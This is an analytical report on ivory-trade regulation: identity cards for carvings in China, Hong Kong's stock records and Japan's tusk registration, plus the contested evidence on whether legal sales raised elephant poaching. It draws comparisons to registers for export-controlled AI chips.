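Chips are easier to date than tusks because each model has a known release date. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips after the controls were in place, so nobody in mainland China can plausibly claim to have bought one before them. Old chips also fall behind newer ones, whereas a tusk from 1985 still makes a good carving. The excuse that chips are old stock therefore weakens with each generation, except where Washington permits new sales of the same model.

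### A register or an amnesty for chips

No government appears to have offered a register of chips already abroad, so its likely effects have to be inferred from the ivory case. A register would be useful because it would establish which chips were already there. If it listed every H800 in a country by serial number, investigators could ask about any unlisted one that turned up later.

Registering chips on the owner's word would repeat the mistake of 1986. The laboratory with 10,000 lawful H800s and 3,000 smuggled ones would list 13,000, and all of them would then have the same standing. Dealers would hurry to bring in more before the deadline, and a laboratory might even list chips it had not yet bought, to leave room for later purchases.

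Requiring proof of purchase would expose most of this, provided that officials checked each serial number against the manufacturer's shipping records as well as the owner's invoice. That check was impossible for ivory, which has no manufacturer. Some honest owners would fail a strict test. A company that bought used A100s from a bankrupt competitor might have only a handwritten receipt, just as some of Hong Kong's ivory had lost its papers while passing between traders. The register would also need a cut-off date earlier than its own announcement, so that chips rushed in after the announcement could not qualify.

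An amnesty goes further than a register, because the government promises not to punish people who declare chips they obtained illegally. It might be worth offering in return for the names of the sellers. The ivory case suggests denying the owner any profit, as the Secretariat proposed for Burundi's private stock. For example, a government could let owners keep using the chips they declared, but not resell them or have them repaired. It would also have to refuse late declarations, because smugglers who expect a second amnesty have a reason to keep buying.

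The harder problem is getting owners to register. Burundi's traders needed papers because their ivory was worth little until it reached a foreign buyer. A Chinese laboratory gets value from its chips by running them where they are, so it has no similar need for papers, and Beijing has no obvious reason to let American officials compile a list. Owners elsewhere might be more willing if they needed American licences for new chips, because a verified record of the chips they already held could help their applications. If BIS obtained the manufacturers' records, it could compile much of the same list without asking the owners, but those records would trace chips only to the first buyer.

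## Certificates that come apart from the goods: carved ivory in China, Hong Kong and Japan

The computer check on tusk numbers worked only until a carver cut the tusk up. If a carver loses a third of a 10-kilogram tusk as dust and offcuts and turns the rest into 50-gram pieces, the result is about 130 pieces without numbers. An inspector can't tell which tusk a piece came from or whether that tusk was registered.

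China, Hong Kong and Japan all allowed ivory sales but required different paperwork for carvings. China required a card for every piece. Hong Kong mostly recorded the total weight each trader held. Japan registered whole tusks and required little or no paperwork for the small items carved from them. Traders found ways around all three systems, though the evidence that they did so to sell poached ivory is much stronger for China and Hong Kong than for Japan.

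### China's card for every carving

China's State Forestry Administration (SFA), then in charge of wildlife, launched its scheme in May 2004 to meet the conditions for buying ivory in a CITES-approved sale. Gabriel, Hua and Wang's *A 2011 Survey of Ivory Markets in China* describes how it worked. A factory or shop first needed a licence, and SFA published the names and addresses of licence holders. By the end of 2011 there were 36 factories and 136 shops. China's 62 tonnes from the 2008 sale arrived in March 2009, and SFA planned to release about 5 tonnes a year so that the stock would last at least a decade. Shared equally, that was about 138 kilograms a year per factory.

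Factories could sell their carvings only to licensed shops. The shop had to get a government identification card for each piece, marked with the factory's letter code, display it with the piece, and give it to the buyer. Cards for pieces over 50 grams carried a photograph. Lighter pieces, such as rings and chopsticks, usually had a simplified card without one. The State Forestry Administration (SFA) declared that each product was "inseparable from its own identification card", but in practice the shopkeeper decided whether the card stayed with the product.

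The annual ration gave factories a motive to cheat. The owner of a factory in Fujian province said that his 120 kilograms would last two months and that he had to carve smuggled ivory to stay open all year. If that was true, he needed 720 kilograms a year, five-sixths of it from illegal sources. The owner of a Guangzhou factory said he put nothing traceable on his smuggled pieces because he didn't want to lose his licence, which had cost him more than a million yuan (about $158,000).

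### What investigators found in the shops

Gabriel, Hua and Wang did their survey for the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW), which campaigns against the ivory trade. In September and October 2011, Chinese-speaking investigators posed as buyers of company gifts at 158 outlets in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Fuzhou and Putian. They chose 57 licensed outlets, including two factories, from SFA's list and came across the other 101, which had no licence.

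Of the 57 licensed outlets, 34 broke the rules, including both factories and 32 of the 55 shops. In 20 of those shops most pieces had no matching card on display, and in 14 the staff discouraged buyers from taking the card. These are 36% and 25% of all licensed shops. Gabriel and colleagues give higher percentages because they count only the 32 offending shops. Staff told buyers that a card could take a year to arrive, or that the piece would cost more with one. Some admitted that the cards were only for passing inspections, and that shops sold cards to unlicensed dealers.

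IFAW also reported that illegal outlets outnumbered legal ones by nearly six to one. That ratio is weak evidence because it depends on how many unlicensed sellers the investigators happened to find, and because a shop with missing cards counts as illegal just as one that sells smuggled tusks does.

TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, isn't neutral either, since it works closely with WWF and supported the closure of China's market, but it reported a lower rate of abuse. In April and May 2017, Zhao and colleagues visited 60 licensed shops that were due to close at the end of that year.

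| | Gabriel and colleagues, 2011 | Zhao and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed outlets visited | 57 | 60 |
| Outlets breaking at least one rule | 34 (60%) | 17 (28%) |
| Shops without matching cards on display | 20 of 55 (36%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Beijing outlets breaking a rule | 22 of 32 (69%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Shanghai outlets breaking a rule | 2 of 8 | None |
| Guangzhou outlets breaking a rule | 7 of 14 | None |

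The two surveys' figures are closer for missing cards than for breaches overall, probably because IFAW's investigators also counted other offences, such as dealing in smuggled ivory. About 70% of Beijing's licensed outlets broke the rules in both surveys, while Shanghai and Guangzhou had no offenders in 2017. Every city used the same card, so local enforcement probably accounts for much of the difference. Sellers in Beijing told IFAW that inspectors came perhaps twice a year and that the markets usually got a warning first. In Fujian, where police had recently arrested a major smuggler, illegal traders were more cautious.

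A missing card doesn't prove that a piece is illegal, since the shop may not have applied for one. And in some illegal sales, the buyer gets no card. One licensed Beijing shop claimed to sell only the tusks of mammoths, an extinct animal whose ivory is legal, but brought out elephant ivory from under the table for TRAFFIC's researchers. The seller had a card too, but said that a buyer couldn't have it.

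### How many sales one card can cover

*Ivory carvers want craft preserved* (Yang, 2017), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, described retailers who showed customers a carving with its certificate and then asked to keep the certificate. Most buyers didn't mind, because they had no use for it. The shop could then reuse it with a similar piece, usually one made from an illegal tusk.

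Suppose, purely for illustration, that each legal carving brings one card into the shop, the buyer leaves the card behind in a fraction r of sales, and the shop always re-uses it to sell a piece of poached ivory. The card covers the first sale for certain, a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on, for an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) sales. Only the first of these is of legal ivory, so a fraction r of all documented sales is of poached ivory.

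The last column assumes that factories turn 5 tonnes of legal ivory into carvings each year and ignores what they lose as waste.

| Share of sales where the shop keeps the card (r) | Sales per card | Share of documented sales that are illegal | Illegal ivory covered per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 tonnes |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 25% | 1.7 tonnes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 5 tonnes |
| 0.75 | 4 | 75% | 15 tonnes |
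| 0.9 | 10 | 90% | 45 tonnes |

Nobody has measured r. If the 14 shops that discouraged buyers kept every card, the other 41 kept none, and all 55 sold equal amounts, r would be about 0.25. In a 2007 poll commissioned by IFAW, 75% of ivory buyers said they would rather pay less and go without the card, which suggests a higher r. If they all did so and shops re-used every card, each card would cover four sales.

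Actual re-use could be well below either figure, since a shop can keep a card and never use it again, or sell poached ivory with no card. The photograph on the card also limits re-use. A bangle's card can't cover a statue but can cover another plain bangle, and a card for a pair of chopsticks may have no photograph. Whatever r was, an inspector who compared a shop's cards with the pieces on its shelves would have seen nothing wrong, because the shop replaced each piece it sold.

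A card was also worth money. In 2017 a pair of ivory chopsticks cost an average of $542 in a licensed shop and $153 on the illegal market. Workmanship or rent may explain some of the difference, but a shop that could pass off smuggled chopsticks as legal stood to earn much of it.

### Hong Kong: a stock that stopped shrinking

After the 1989 ban, Hong Kong let traders keep selling the ivory they already held until it ran out. Each year they reported the total weight of their stock to the Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department (AFCD), which licensed them to hold that amount. AFCD required serial numbers on whole tusks and large cut pieces, but it had no record linking a carving to a tusk.

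The figures in *How World's Largest Legal Ivory Market Fuels Demand for Illegal Ivory* (Neme, 2015) come largely from an investigation by the campaign group WildAid. Hong Kong's commercial stocks fell from 665 tonnes in 1989 (the 474 tonnes given earlier is a different count of the same stock) to 116.5 tonnes in 2011, an average drop of about 25 tonnes a year. Over the next three years they fell by only about 5 tonnes in total, and in 2012 they rose. Meanwhile, the number of visitors from mainland China, who made up 90% of ivory buyers, more than doubled between 2008 and 2014. WildAid calculated from expected sales that the stock should have run out by 2004.

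The figures alone don't prove that traders were restocking with poached ivory. WildAid's date depends on its estimate of sales, and shopkeepers complained to other investigators that business was poor. Traders could also take ivory off the register as "inactive" and later put it back, which would explain a small rise without any new tusks, though it was also an easy way to add poached ivory. A trader whom investigators secretly filmed gave more direct evidence. He said that after selling an item, he could use illegal ivory to make another and "top up my stock again". AFCD recorded only weights, so its records would not show the replacement.

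Hong Kong's papers also helped traders get ivory into mainland China. *China's Old Loopholes, New Hopes* (Crosta, Sutherland and Beckner, 2015) describes what dealers told undercover investigators from the campaign group Elephant Action League in 2015. A Beijing company with five licensed shops carved ivory at its own business in Hong Kong and then imported the finished pieces. China's ration applied to raw ivory, so the carvings didn't count against it, and they could get mainland certificates directly. That would have been lawful if the ivory was old. But one of the company's traders also said that paying the right people in Hong Kong quickly produced papers for ivory of any origin. He may have been exaggerating to impress a customer, but if he was telling the truth, a bribe in Hong Kong could lead to a genuine certificate on the mainland.

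AFCD said its controls were strict. It had eight full-time inspectors for more than 400 licensed traders, and when WildAid surveyed 94 shops in 2014 and 2015, only one complied fully with the rules on displaying licences. In 2015 the department announced a nine-point plan that included tamper-proof holograms on old raw ivory, marks on carvings as well as tusks, and regular reports of changes in stock. One of the filmed traders said that when the ban began he had proposed a similar "passport" to track ivory from the tusk to a photographed and weighed product, but that the government thought it was too much trouble. Hong Kong has since banned the trade.

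### Japan: registered tusks and unregistered pieces

Japan still has a legal ivory market. Since 1995, owners have had to register each whole tusk before selling it, and the tusk's registration card goes with it to the buyer. When someone cuts up the tusk, the card goes back to the registrar. The pieces don't need registering, though they make up nearly all of the trade. *Ivory Towers* (Kitade and Nishino 2017), another TRAFFIC study, counted about 5,000 ivory items on sale in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto in 2017, and fewer than 1% were whole tusks. Of those, 68% lacked the card that the law requires.

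Japan's proof of origin for whole tusks was also weak, as it had been in the CITES registration of 1986. Until July 2019, owners could register a tusk with their own declaration and the testimony of a third party. According to *Opportunity for Action* (2025), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, owners registered more than 155 tonnes as pre-ban ivory between 2011 and 2019. Since July 2019 they have also had to supply objective evidence, such as a radiocarbon date.

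The rule on radiocarbon testing changed too late for most of the stock. In slides shown to a panel reviewing the law, *第９回適正な象牙取引の推進に関する官民協議会（象牙取引関係）結果報告* (2026), Japan's Ministry of the Environment compares 463 registered tusks that had a radiocarbon test with 33,606 that didn't. The untested group probably includes the tusks from the two CITES-approved sales, whose origin nobody doubts. New registrations fell steeply after the change, and the tested tusks averaged 16.2 kilograms, against 11.5 for the untested ones. Perhaps owners thought that only large tusks were worth testing, or some owners of smaller ones feared the result. The ministry hasn't identified the cause, and the pandemic, which began within months of the change, may also have reduced registrations.

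The Japanese government tried to make carvings traceable to registered tusks. Since June 2018, a dealer who cuts up a tusk has had to write a slip with the tusk's registration number for each piece that weighs at least 1 kilogram and is at least 20 centimetres long. A piece below either limit needs no slip, so personal seals, Japan's typical ivory product, are exempt.

Police believe dealers have exploited this. In February 2026 METI, Japan's trade ministry, announced that police had acted against two registered ivory dealers and a third person over the transfer of whole tusks. One of the dealers allegedly passed on unregistered tusks, had them cut into pieces under 1 kilogram and 20 centimetres, and sold the pieces to customers. In June 2025, police accused a shop of failing to write slips and of misdescribing its ivory products. METI has also warned dealers against selling real ivory online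 as "ivory-style" goods, which is a way to evade the rules altogether.

The government's main defence is that poached ivory isn't entering Japan. The Ministry of the Environment's *FAQ on Ivory* (2020) says that officials had confirmed no case of foreign poached ivory being laundered through the Japanese market, and that criminals have little reason to smuggle ivory into a country that already has so much. Japan lawfully imported about 2,090 tonnes between 1981 and 2009, and the ministry estimates that carvers had used about 740 tonnes of it.

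TRAFFIC's evidence partly supports this. Between 2011 and 2016, authorities seized over 2.4 tonnes of ivory illegally exported from Japan, mostly to China, but only 43 kilograms on its way into Japan. The tusks that police say dealers cut up illegally may well have entered Japan lawfully decades ago. In that case the dealers were evading the ban on selling unregistered tusks, and no recent poaching was involved. Kitade and Nishino concluded that Japan's market contributed to illegal trade but found little evidence that it contributed directly to poaching.

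The absence of confirmed cases is still weaker evidence than the ministry suggests, because once a tusk has been carved into seals, investigators have no record to check them against. The large old stock also makes the figures hard to reconcile. Subtracting 740 tonnes from 2,090 leaves about 1,350, but Japan's declared stock in February 2024 was 251 tonnes, according to the conservation group JWCS. If the ministry's estimates are right, most of the difference is in private homes, where owners don't have to register it and nobody could tell if a few tonnes had come from somewhere else.

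Other governments have so far accepted Japan's position. *適正な象牙取引の推進に関する環境省の取組について* (2026), a note by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, records that Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Niger and Senegal proposed a decision at the CITES conference in late 2025 calling for Japan to close its market. The European Union, the United States and several Asian and southern African countries opposed the proposal, and it failed. The same note lists nine joint inspections of ivory dealers by the two ministries during the year. Japan has about 8,900 registered premises.

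In July 2026 the panel reviewing the law published its final report through Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The panel acknowledged that dealers have cut ivory small enough to avoid the slips, but it left open whether to change the rule. It warned that stricter limits could lead dealers to cut the ivory even smaller, or create a new black market. Conservation groups expect the government to propose a revised law in 2027.

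### What a better certificate would have needed

The failures in the three places suggest several improvements, though no government has tested them together.

The most useful safeguard would be a central record that cancels a card when the shop sells the piece. A second sale on the same card would then show up, as a repeated tusk number did in Cambridge. Shops could still sell without recording the sale, so buyers would need a reason to insist that they record it. China could, for example, have refused to let anyone resell or auction a piece without a card in the owner's name. That would have mattered more to people who bought ivory as an investment than to someone buying a bangle to wear.

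Officials would also have to compare weights at the factory. If a workshop receives a 10-kilogram tusk, the cards it gets should cover no more than 10 kilograms of carvings, less a realistic allowance for waste. The Hong Kong trader's passport would have done this, and it needs no minimum size. In September 2026 four conservation groups asked Japan's environment minister for part of this. Their letter, summarised in JTEF's *新しい環境大臣へ象牙取引規制強化を求める要望書を提出*, proposes registering more kinds of ivory and requiring slips for more pieces. Dealers would also have to refuse any piece that should have a slip but doesn't.

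A mark on the carving itself would be harder to transfer to another piece than a card, but carvers and collectors might object to a code on a small figure, and a bead has no room for one. AI chips are easier to identify because companies install them in servers whole, and each chip keeps its serial number.

Each of these measures would add to the cost of legal ivory, which already sold for more than smuggled ivory. Japanese dealers complain that even craftsmen who only engrave a customer's seal or repair its cord must pay registration fees. A perfect card would have helped only in shops that had to show one. It would not have affected the 101 unlicensed sellers in IFAW's survey, some of whom sold ivory beneath government posters warning against the illegal trade.

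## Whether legal sales raise or lower illegal supply: the ivory evidence

The Chinese shops that re-used their cards helped to sell poached ivory, but their legal carvings may also have drawn customers away from illegal sellers, and it isn't obvious which effect was larger. The main evidence comes from the one-off sale of about 107 tonnes in 2008. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same records of dead elephants.

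### The case for selling

Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe store tusks from elephants that died naturally or that officials shot to control herds, and their governments would like to sell the tusks. *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, a 2016 World Bank blog post by Do, Levchenko and Ma, summarises the argument. Countries with stable or growing herds feel that the ban on ivory trade penalises them for their success. They argue that sales would help pay for conservation and give people who live near elephants a reason to tolerate them. Countries with small or shrinking herds mostly oppose sales because they expect more poaching.

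The economic argument for legal sales is that they draw buyers away from illegal sellers, who then have to cut their prices, and this makes poaching less profitable. The profits are large enough for this to matter. In 2014, traders could buy tusks in Africa for less than $150 a kilogram and sell them in China for well over ten times as much, according to *The complex policy issue of elephant ivory stockpile management* (’t Sas-Rolfes, Moyle and Stiles, 2014).

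These three researchers want governments to keep their ivory and the option of selling it. They object to publicly burning and crushing tusks because destroying ivory removes possible supply, which tends to raise the price. Seizures can have a similar effect, since poachers may kill more elephants to replace the tusks they lost.

’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues make a more original argument about speculators, dealers who buy tusks to store rather than carve. Ivory keeps for decades, and a hoard gains value as elephants become rarer. A government that keeps its stockpile can threaten to sell it and lower the value of these hoards, but it loses that option if it burns the tusks. ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues admit that traders have long laundered illegal ivory through the legal trade.

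Conservation Action Trust's *Why we should burn the ivory* argues the opposite, that if every government burned its ivory at once, the same speculators would conclude that ivory had no commercial future and stop hoarding it. Both arguments rest on guesses about what criminals expect, with little evidence on either side.

### Three effects of a legal sale

*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, working paper, 2016, revised 2019) treats legal and illegal ivory as separate products with linked markets. In its model, a legal sale changes illegal trade in three ways.

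The displacement effect is the fall in illegal sales when buyers turn to legal goods. The demand effect is the rise in illegal sales because legal ivory attracts new buyers. Some feel less ashamed or afraid of buying ivory once they see it on open sale, and others buy illegal pieces believing they are legal. The masking effect is the fall in the cost or risk of illegal supply when similar legal goods are on sale, as when shops used the cards issued for legal carvings to sell poached ones.

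If L is the amount sold legally, the change in illegal output is:

(−s + a·s − m·d) × L / (s − d)

When the price rises by one unit, illegal suppliers sell s more units of ivory and the amount illegal buyers want changes by d, which is negative because they buy less. Each unit of legal ivory adds a units to illegal demand and m units to illegal supply at any given price. The three terms in the first bracket are the displacement, demand and masking effects, in that order.

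The table below uses invented values of s = 2, d = −1 and a legal sale of 100 units. The price column follows from the same equations.

| Effects at work | a | m | Change in illegal price | Change in illegal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement only | 0 | 0 | −33 | −67 |
| Displacement and demand | 0.8 | 0 | −7 | −13 |
| Displacement and masking | 0 | 1 | −67 | −33 |
| All three | 0.8 | 1 | −40 | +20 |

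When displacement is the only effect, 100 units of legal ivory replace only 67 units of illegal ivory, because the lower price attracts some extra buyers. When the demand and masking effects are added, illegal output rises, although neither would have been enough to raise it on its own.

A falling price alone does not show whether poaching has risen or fallen. In the table, the price falls in every row, and it falls further in the last row, where poaching rises, than in the first, where poaching drops the most. Illegal ivory may be cheaper because buyers have gone elsewhere or because sellers can supply it at less risk. In this model only a rising price is conclusive, because the price rises only if new demand outweighs the other effects, and then poaching rises too.

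In this model, the size of the sale doesn't affect the direction of the change either. A larger sale would only have magnified whatever effect it had, so the model doesn't support some analysts' claim that the 2008 sale failed to reduce poaching because it was too small.

*The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a 10% rise in price increases the supply of illegal ivory by only about 4%. If, for illustration, buyers cut their purchases by 10% when the price rises by 10%, then s is 0.4 times d, rather than twice d as in the table. Because poachers respond so weakly to price, 100 tonnes of legal ivory would replace only about 29 tonnes of illegal ivory through displacement alone. Masking would outweigh that benefit if each legal tonne let in more than 0.4 tonnes of poached ivory at the same price, compared with 2 tonnes in the table.

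### The 2008 sale as a test

CITES could not judge the effect of the 1999 sale because it had no earlier figures on poaching. It then set up the Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE) programme, which began collecting data in 2002. Rangers at selected sites in Africa and Asia record each elephant carcass they find and whether poachers killed the animal. The main measure is the Proportion of Illegally Killed Elephants (PIKE), the number of poached elephants divided by the total number of carcasses found.

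Because PIKE is a proportion, it won't change if a patrol searches twice as hard and finds about twice as many carcasses of both kinds. But changes in natural deaths also affect it. In 2009 a drought killed many elephants at two Kenyan sites, which lowered the combined figure for all sites.

Hsiang and Sekar used 562 annual PIKE figures from 77 sites in 38 countries, covering 2003 to 2013. They compared each site with its own average, so that sites with consistently heavy poaching would not distort the result, and looked for a sudden change in 2008. That July, the CITES Standing Committee approved China as a buyer, a year after rejecting it in a six-to-six vote.

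Average PIKE, the proportion of recorded elephant carcasses that were illegally killed, was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from then on. After allowing for trends before and after, Hsiang and Sekar estimate a sudden jump of 0.13. The implied increase in poaching is proportionally larger than the increase in PIKE. An average site recorded about 13.6 natural or lawful deaths in 2007, so a PIKE of 0.34 implies about 7 poached elephants. In 2008 there were about 13.1 such deaths, so a PIKE of 0.47 implies about 11.6 poached elephants, or 66% more.

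Hsiang and Sekar estimate that seizures of smuggled ivory also rose after the sale, by 3.4 a year per African country, or about 71%, from an average of 4.8. They measured the increase from 2009 because tusks take months to reach a port. They relied on African seizures partly because China's figures soared in 2009, when its officials began counting small personal items. They treat the seizures only as supporting evidence, since more active customs enforcement also increases seizures.

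The jump in PIKE was about the same size under several assumptions about trends, but less certain in some checks. Including the irregular first year of data reduced it to about 0.10. Using only two or three years on either side of 2008 gave similar estimates, but with too few observations to rule out chance. Hsiang and Sekar also looked for sudden changes that might point to another cause, and found no jump in 2008 in Chinese purchases of gold, jewellery and diamonds or in the available figures on rhino, tiger and leopard poaching.

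### The dispute over the jump

The first detailed criticism came from Fiona Underwood, a statistician who sits on the technical advisory group for CITES's elephant monitoring. The group adopted much of her criticism in CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). By the group's analysis, PIKE began rising in 2006 and climbed steadily to a peak in 2011, apart from the dip in 2009. On that view, poaching was already increasing when CITES approved the sale, and the trend did not change in 2008.

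The two sides got different results mainly because they weighted the sites differently. Hsiang and Sekar's main estimate counts every site equally. At a site where rangers find two carcasses a year, PIKE can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single poached elephant changes it by 0.5. The advisers said that sites with more carcasses must count for more, and that the jump disappears when they do.

Do, Levchenko and Ma examined the same data by site size. Of the 77 sites, 24 averaged fewer than three carcasses a year, while seven accounted for more than half of the poached elephants. The jump appeared only at the small sites. Reclassifying seven carcasses at those sites, out of nearly 1,000 that rangers recorded in 2008, made the jump statistically insignificant. They suggested that rangers, with new European money for training, might have become better at recognising poached animals. Rangers who can't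 establish a cause of death record it as unknown, and PIKE counts such deaths as not poached. Recognising more of the poached animals therefore raises PIKE even if poaching hasn't changed.

Hsiang and Sekar answered the advisers in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), which Kenya submitted to that year's CITES conference. When they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses, the jump was 0.128, almost the same as the original 0.129. They were right not to weight each year by its own count, because poaching itself adds carcasses and so gives bad years more influence. Suppose a site has 8 natural deaths every year, with 2 poached elephants in a quiet year and 32 in a bad one. PIKE is 0.2 in the quiet year and 0.8 in the bad one, an average of 0.5, but weighting by each year's carcasses raises the average to 0.68.

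This reply answers the charge that weighting makes the result disappear, but it doesn't fully answer the World Bank post. The large sites matter most for estimating how many elephants the sale killed, and the two teams disagree about whether those sites show a jump. In the 2019 revision, Hsiang and Sekar let the effect vary with site size and found about the same jump at nearly all sizes. Do and colleagues split the sites into two groups by size and found no jump in the group of larger sites. Reclassifying the seven carcasses does less damage to the result than it sounds, because an estimate can lose statistical significance without falling to zero.

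Prices were also disputed. Do, Levchenko and Ma found no break in raw ivory prices in 2008 in either China or sub-Saharan Africa. The Chinese price is weak evidence, for the reason shown in the table. The African price is better evidence, because a legal market in China doesn't lower the cost of poaching in Africa, so the sale could have increased poaching only if dealers offered poachers more. African price records are patchy, though, and could easily fail to show a rise in one year.

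The advisers also listed other possible causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and a nine-year moratorium on further sales. Hsiang and Sekar replied that CITES agreed to the moratorium in 2007, and that the shipping study the advisers cited described a fall in prices in 2009. They added that they had never called the sale the only cause of the rise in poaching.

Neither side resolved a problem with the timing within 2008. Hsiang and Sekar had only yearly figures, and CITES approved China in July. If poaching stayed at its old level until the end of that month, it would have had to run at about two and a half times that level from August to December to make the whole year 66% worse. That is more than Hsiang and Sekar's estimates imply for any later year. If dealers instead reacted from April, after CITES inspectors returned satisfied from a visit to China in March, poaching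 at about 1.9 times the old level would have been enough. Monthly figures could help settle this. CITES has them, but told Hsiang and Sekar that it couldn't share them because of its agreements with the countries that collect the data.

### How much the sale could have done

The sale's physical effect was probably small, since China planned to release only about 5 tonnes a year. ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues suggest that smugglers were bringing 150 to 200 tonnes a year into Asia, assuming that officials seized a fifth of it. If each legal tonne displaced 0.29 tonnes of illegal ivory, the sale displaced about 1.5 tonnes a year, too little for any monitoring programme to detect.

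The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that the carvings themselves caused a 66% rise in killing. An increase of that size would account for 60 to 80 of those 150 to 200 tonnes, or 12 to 16 tonnes of poached ivory for each tonne China released. Re-used cards alone could explain that only if shops kept more than nine cards in ten. Japan was also releasing ivory, which would lower the ratio somewhat. But the rise in PIKE appeared in 2008, the year before the legal tusks reached China. If the sale caused the surge, it must have done so mainly by changing what dealers and buyers expected. Hsiang and Sekar make a similar argument, calling the approval of China as a buyer a signal to the market.

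’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues offer a rival explanation that also centers on expectations. They agree that something changed in 2008 or 2009, but think speculators caused it. Interest rates had collapsed, so storing tusks meant giving up less interest. By 2013, licensed Chinese factories had used only 13.8 of the 18 tonnes allocated to them, which suggests that demand for carvings was flat. There were also too few carvers to work all the ivory arriving. The three researchers call their own evidence circumstantial, and the factory figures cover only the legal market.

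Both sides agree that poachers killed a much larger share of elephants after 2008 than before 2006. None of the studies found that the 2008 sale reduced poaching, as its advocates had hoped, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The 66% jump is weaker evidence than its wide use in campaigns suggests, because it rests on annual data and a contested treatment of small sites. Overall, the evidence leans mildly against selling. The 1999 sale adds little, but Save the Elephants' *Can elephants survive a continued ivory trade ban*, a reprinted opinion piece by Stiles, notes that the ivory industries of China, Taiwan and Japan kept shrinking after it, so a legal sale doesn't always revive demand.

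### Closing the legal markets

If legal sales encourage poaching, closing legal markets should reduce it. China ended its domestic trade at the end of 2017, and the United States, Thailand and European governments also closed or restricted theirs. Poaching is now much lower. *Is Ivory Trafficking on the Verge of Another Surge?* (Stiles 2026) reports, using MIKE figures from the 2025 CITES conference, that poachers killed more than half of the elephants found dead at African sites from 2008 to 2018, and well under half since. According to IFAW's *Protecting the welfare of elephant populations*, Africa's share for 2020 was the lowest since 2003.

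However, the decline started long before the closures. PIKE peaked in 2011, fell until 2017 and hardly changed in 2018, the first full year after China's ban, according to a UN text carried by Scoop. The exact level in 2018 depends on the method. The Journal of African Elephants reproduces a CITES count of 520 poached elephants among 1,235 carcasses that year, or 42%.

In 2016, before the ban, CITES's secretary-general attributed the decline in elephant poaching to extra patrols, better methods of tracing tusks and China's campaign against corruption, as reported in Africanews' *Elephant poaching in Africa down but still far too high* (2016). Courts have since convicted several major traffickers. A June 2025 Mongabay article, listed by the Environmental Information Service Namibia, describes a slump in trafficking that began during the pandemic and has persisted. UNODC's *World wildlife crime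 report 2024* (2024) credits a combination of measures against supply and demand.

A time lag can't explain why PIKE began to fall in 2011, six years before China's closure. The Elephant Protection Initiative, which campaigned for the closures, argues that a lag made the fall slow at first and faster in recent years. CITES's advisers dismissed the claim about 2008 partly because two events in the same year need not be cause and effect, and that objection applies at least as strongly here. *CoP20 CITES* (2025), from the art dealers' confederation CINOA, similarly complains of a lack of hard evidence linking legal markets in Europe and America to poaching.

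Prices are better evidence in this case. By the same model, closing the legal market should raise the illegal price, because it removes legal competition and makes illegal ivory harder to disguise. The price can fall only if a great many buyers leave, whether because of the closure or for another reason. Cruise (2024), in *Elephant poaching in Africa is on the decline*, reports that UNODC found collapsing prices, so demand probably did fall. Publicity campaigns and a weaker market for luxury goods in China may have contributed to that fall along with the closures.

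CITES warns that uneven reporting and changes in natural deaths can bias PIKE. A severe drought, for example, would make poaching look less common by raising natural deaths. Still, a fall this large and long is unlikely to be an artefact. The closures clearly didn't set off the surge in poaching that a strong displacement effect would have caused. But they removed only a few tonnes of legal ivory a year, so they were a weak test of that effect.

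### Namibia's 46 tonnes

At the CITES conference in Samarkand in late 2025, Namibia asked to sell about 46 tonnes of raw ivory from its registered government stocks. According to Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20*, southern African governments argued for trade based on sustainable use, and Namibia cited its conservation record to support its rhino proposals. The Parties rejected the ivory proposal in a secret ballot, with about 79% voting against. They also rejected Namibia's requests to sell rhino horn and, according to Humane World for Animals, a separate proposal to loosen the rules on elephants from all four southern African countries.

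In *CITES rejects bid to reopen trade in elephant ivory and rhino horn!* (2025), a statement recorded by Namibia's Environmental Information Service, campaigners repeated the argument that sales would increase demand and warned that they could start a new wave of poaching. The main statistical support for that fear is Hsiang and Sekar's study, which concerns a sale to China when its licensed ivory shops were still open.

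With China's market closed, Japan would have been the most likely buyer. It already had 251 tonnes of declared stock, so another 46 tonnes would have increased the ivory available as cover by less than a fifth. The greater risk was that dealers elsewhere would take the sale as a sign that other markets might reopen. ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues, however, would expect the refusal to encourage hoarders, because they now have less reason to fear that governments will flood the market. The vote settled the policy without providing new evidence on either point.

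### The seizures of 2026

Several large seizures in 2026 have raised doubts that the decline will last. Stiles counts four of more than 500 kilograms by mid-August, a weight investigators treat as a sign of organised crime.

| When | Where | What officials seized |
|---|---|---|
| March | Zambia | 550 kg, with 10 arrests |
| April | Tanzania | 504 tusks, weight unpublished |
| Early August | Vietnam | 1,193 kg, in hollowed logs from the Republic of Congo |
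| Mid-August | Laos | Up to 1,756 kg, with 11 arrests |

Stiles estimates that the Tanzanian tusks weighed well over 2,500 kilograms. Police arrested a North Korean man, who never appeared in court and was later reportedly deported. The Lao figure is uncertain because Stiles reports it as ivory, while another Lao account describes about 1.7 tonnes of mixed wildlife products. Mongabay's *Zambia seizes half-ton of ivory in major illegal wildlife crime operation* (2026) credits intelligence from the Environmental Investigation Agency for the Zambian arrests.

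In October, officials in Thailand found about 400 more pieces hidden inside logs from Zambia, in containers declared as processed timber, according to Mongabay's *Thailand seizes ivory shipment from Zambia, to launch DNA investigation* (2026). The smugglers hid the ivory without trying to make it look legal, as in the shipment described in Mongabay's *Vietnam seizes 1.2 tons of ivory, plus big cat bones* (2026). That is consistent with most legal markets having closed, though traffickers also hid ivory in cargo when those markets were open.

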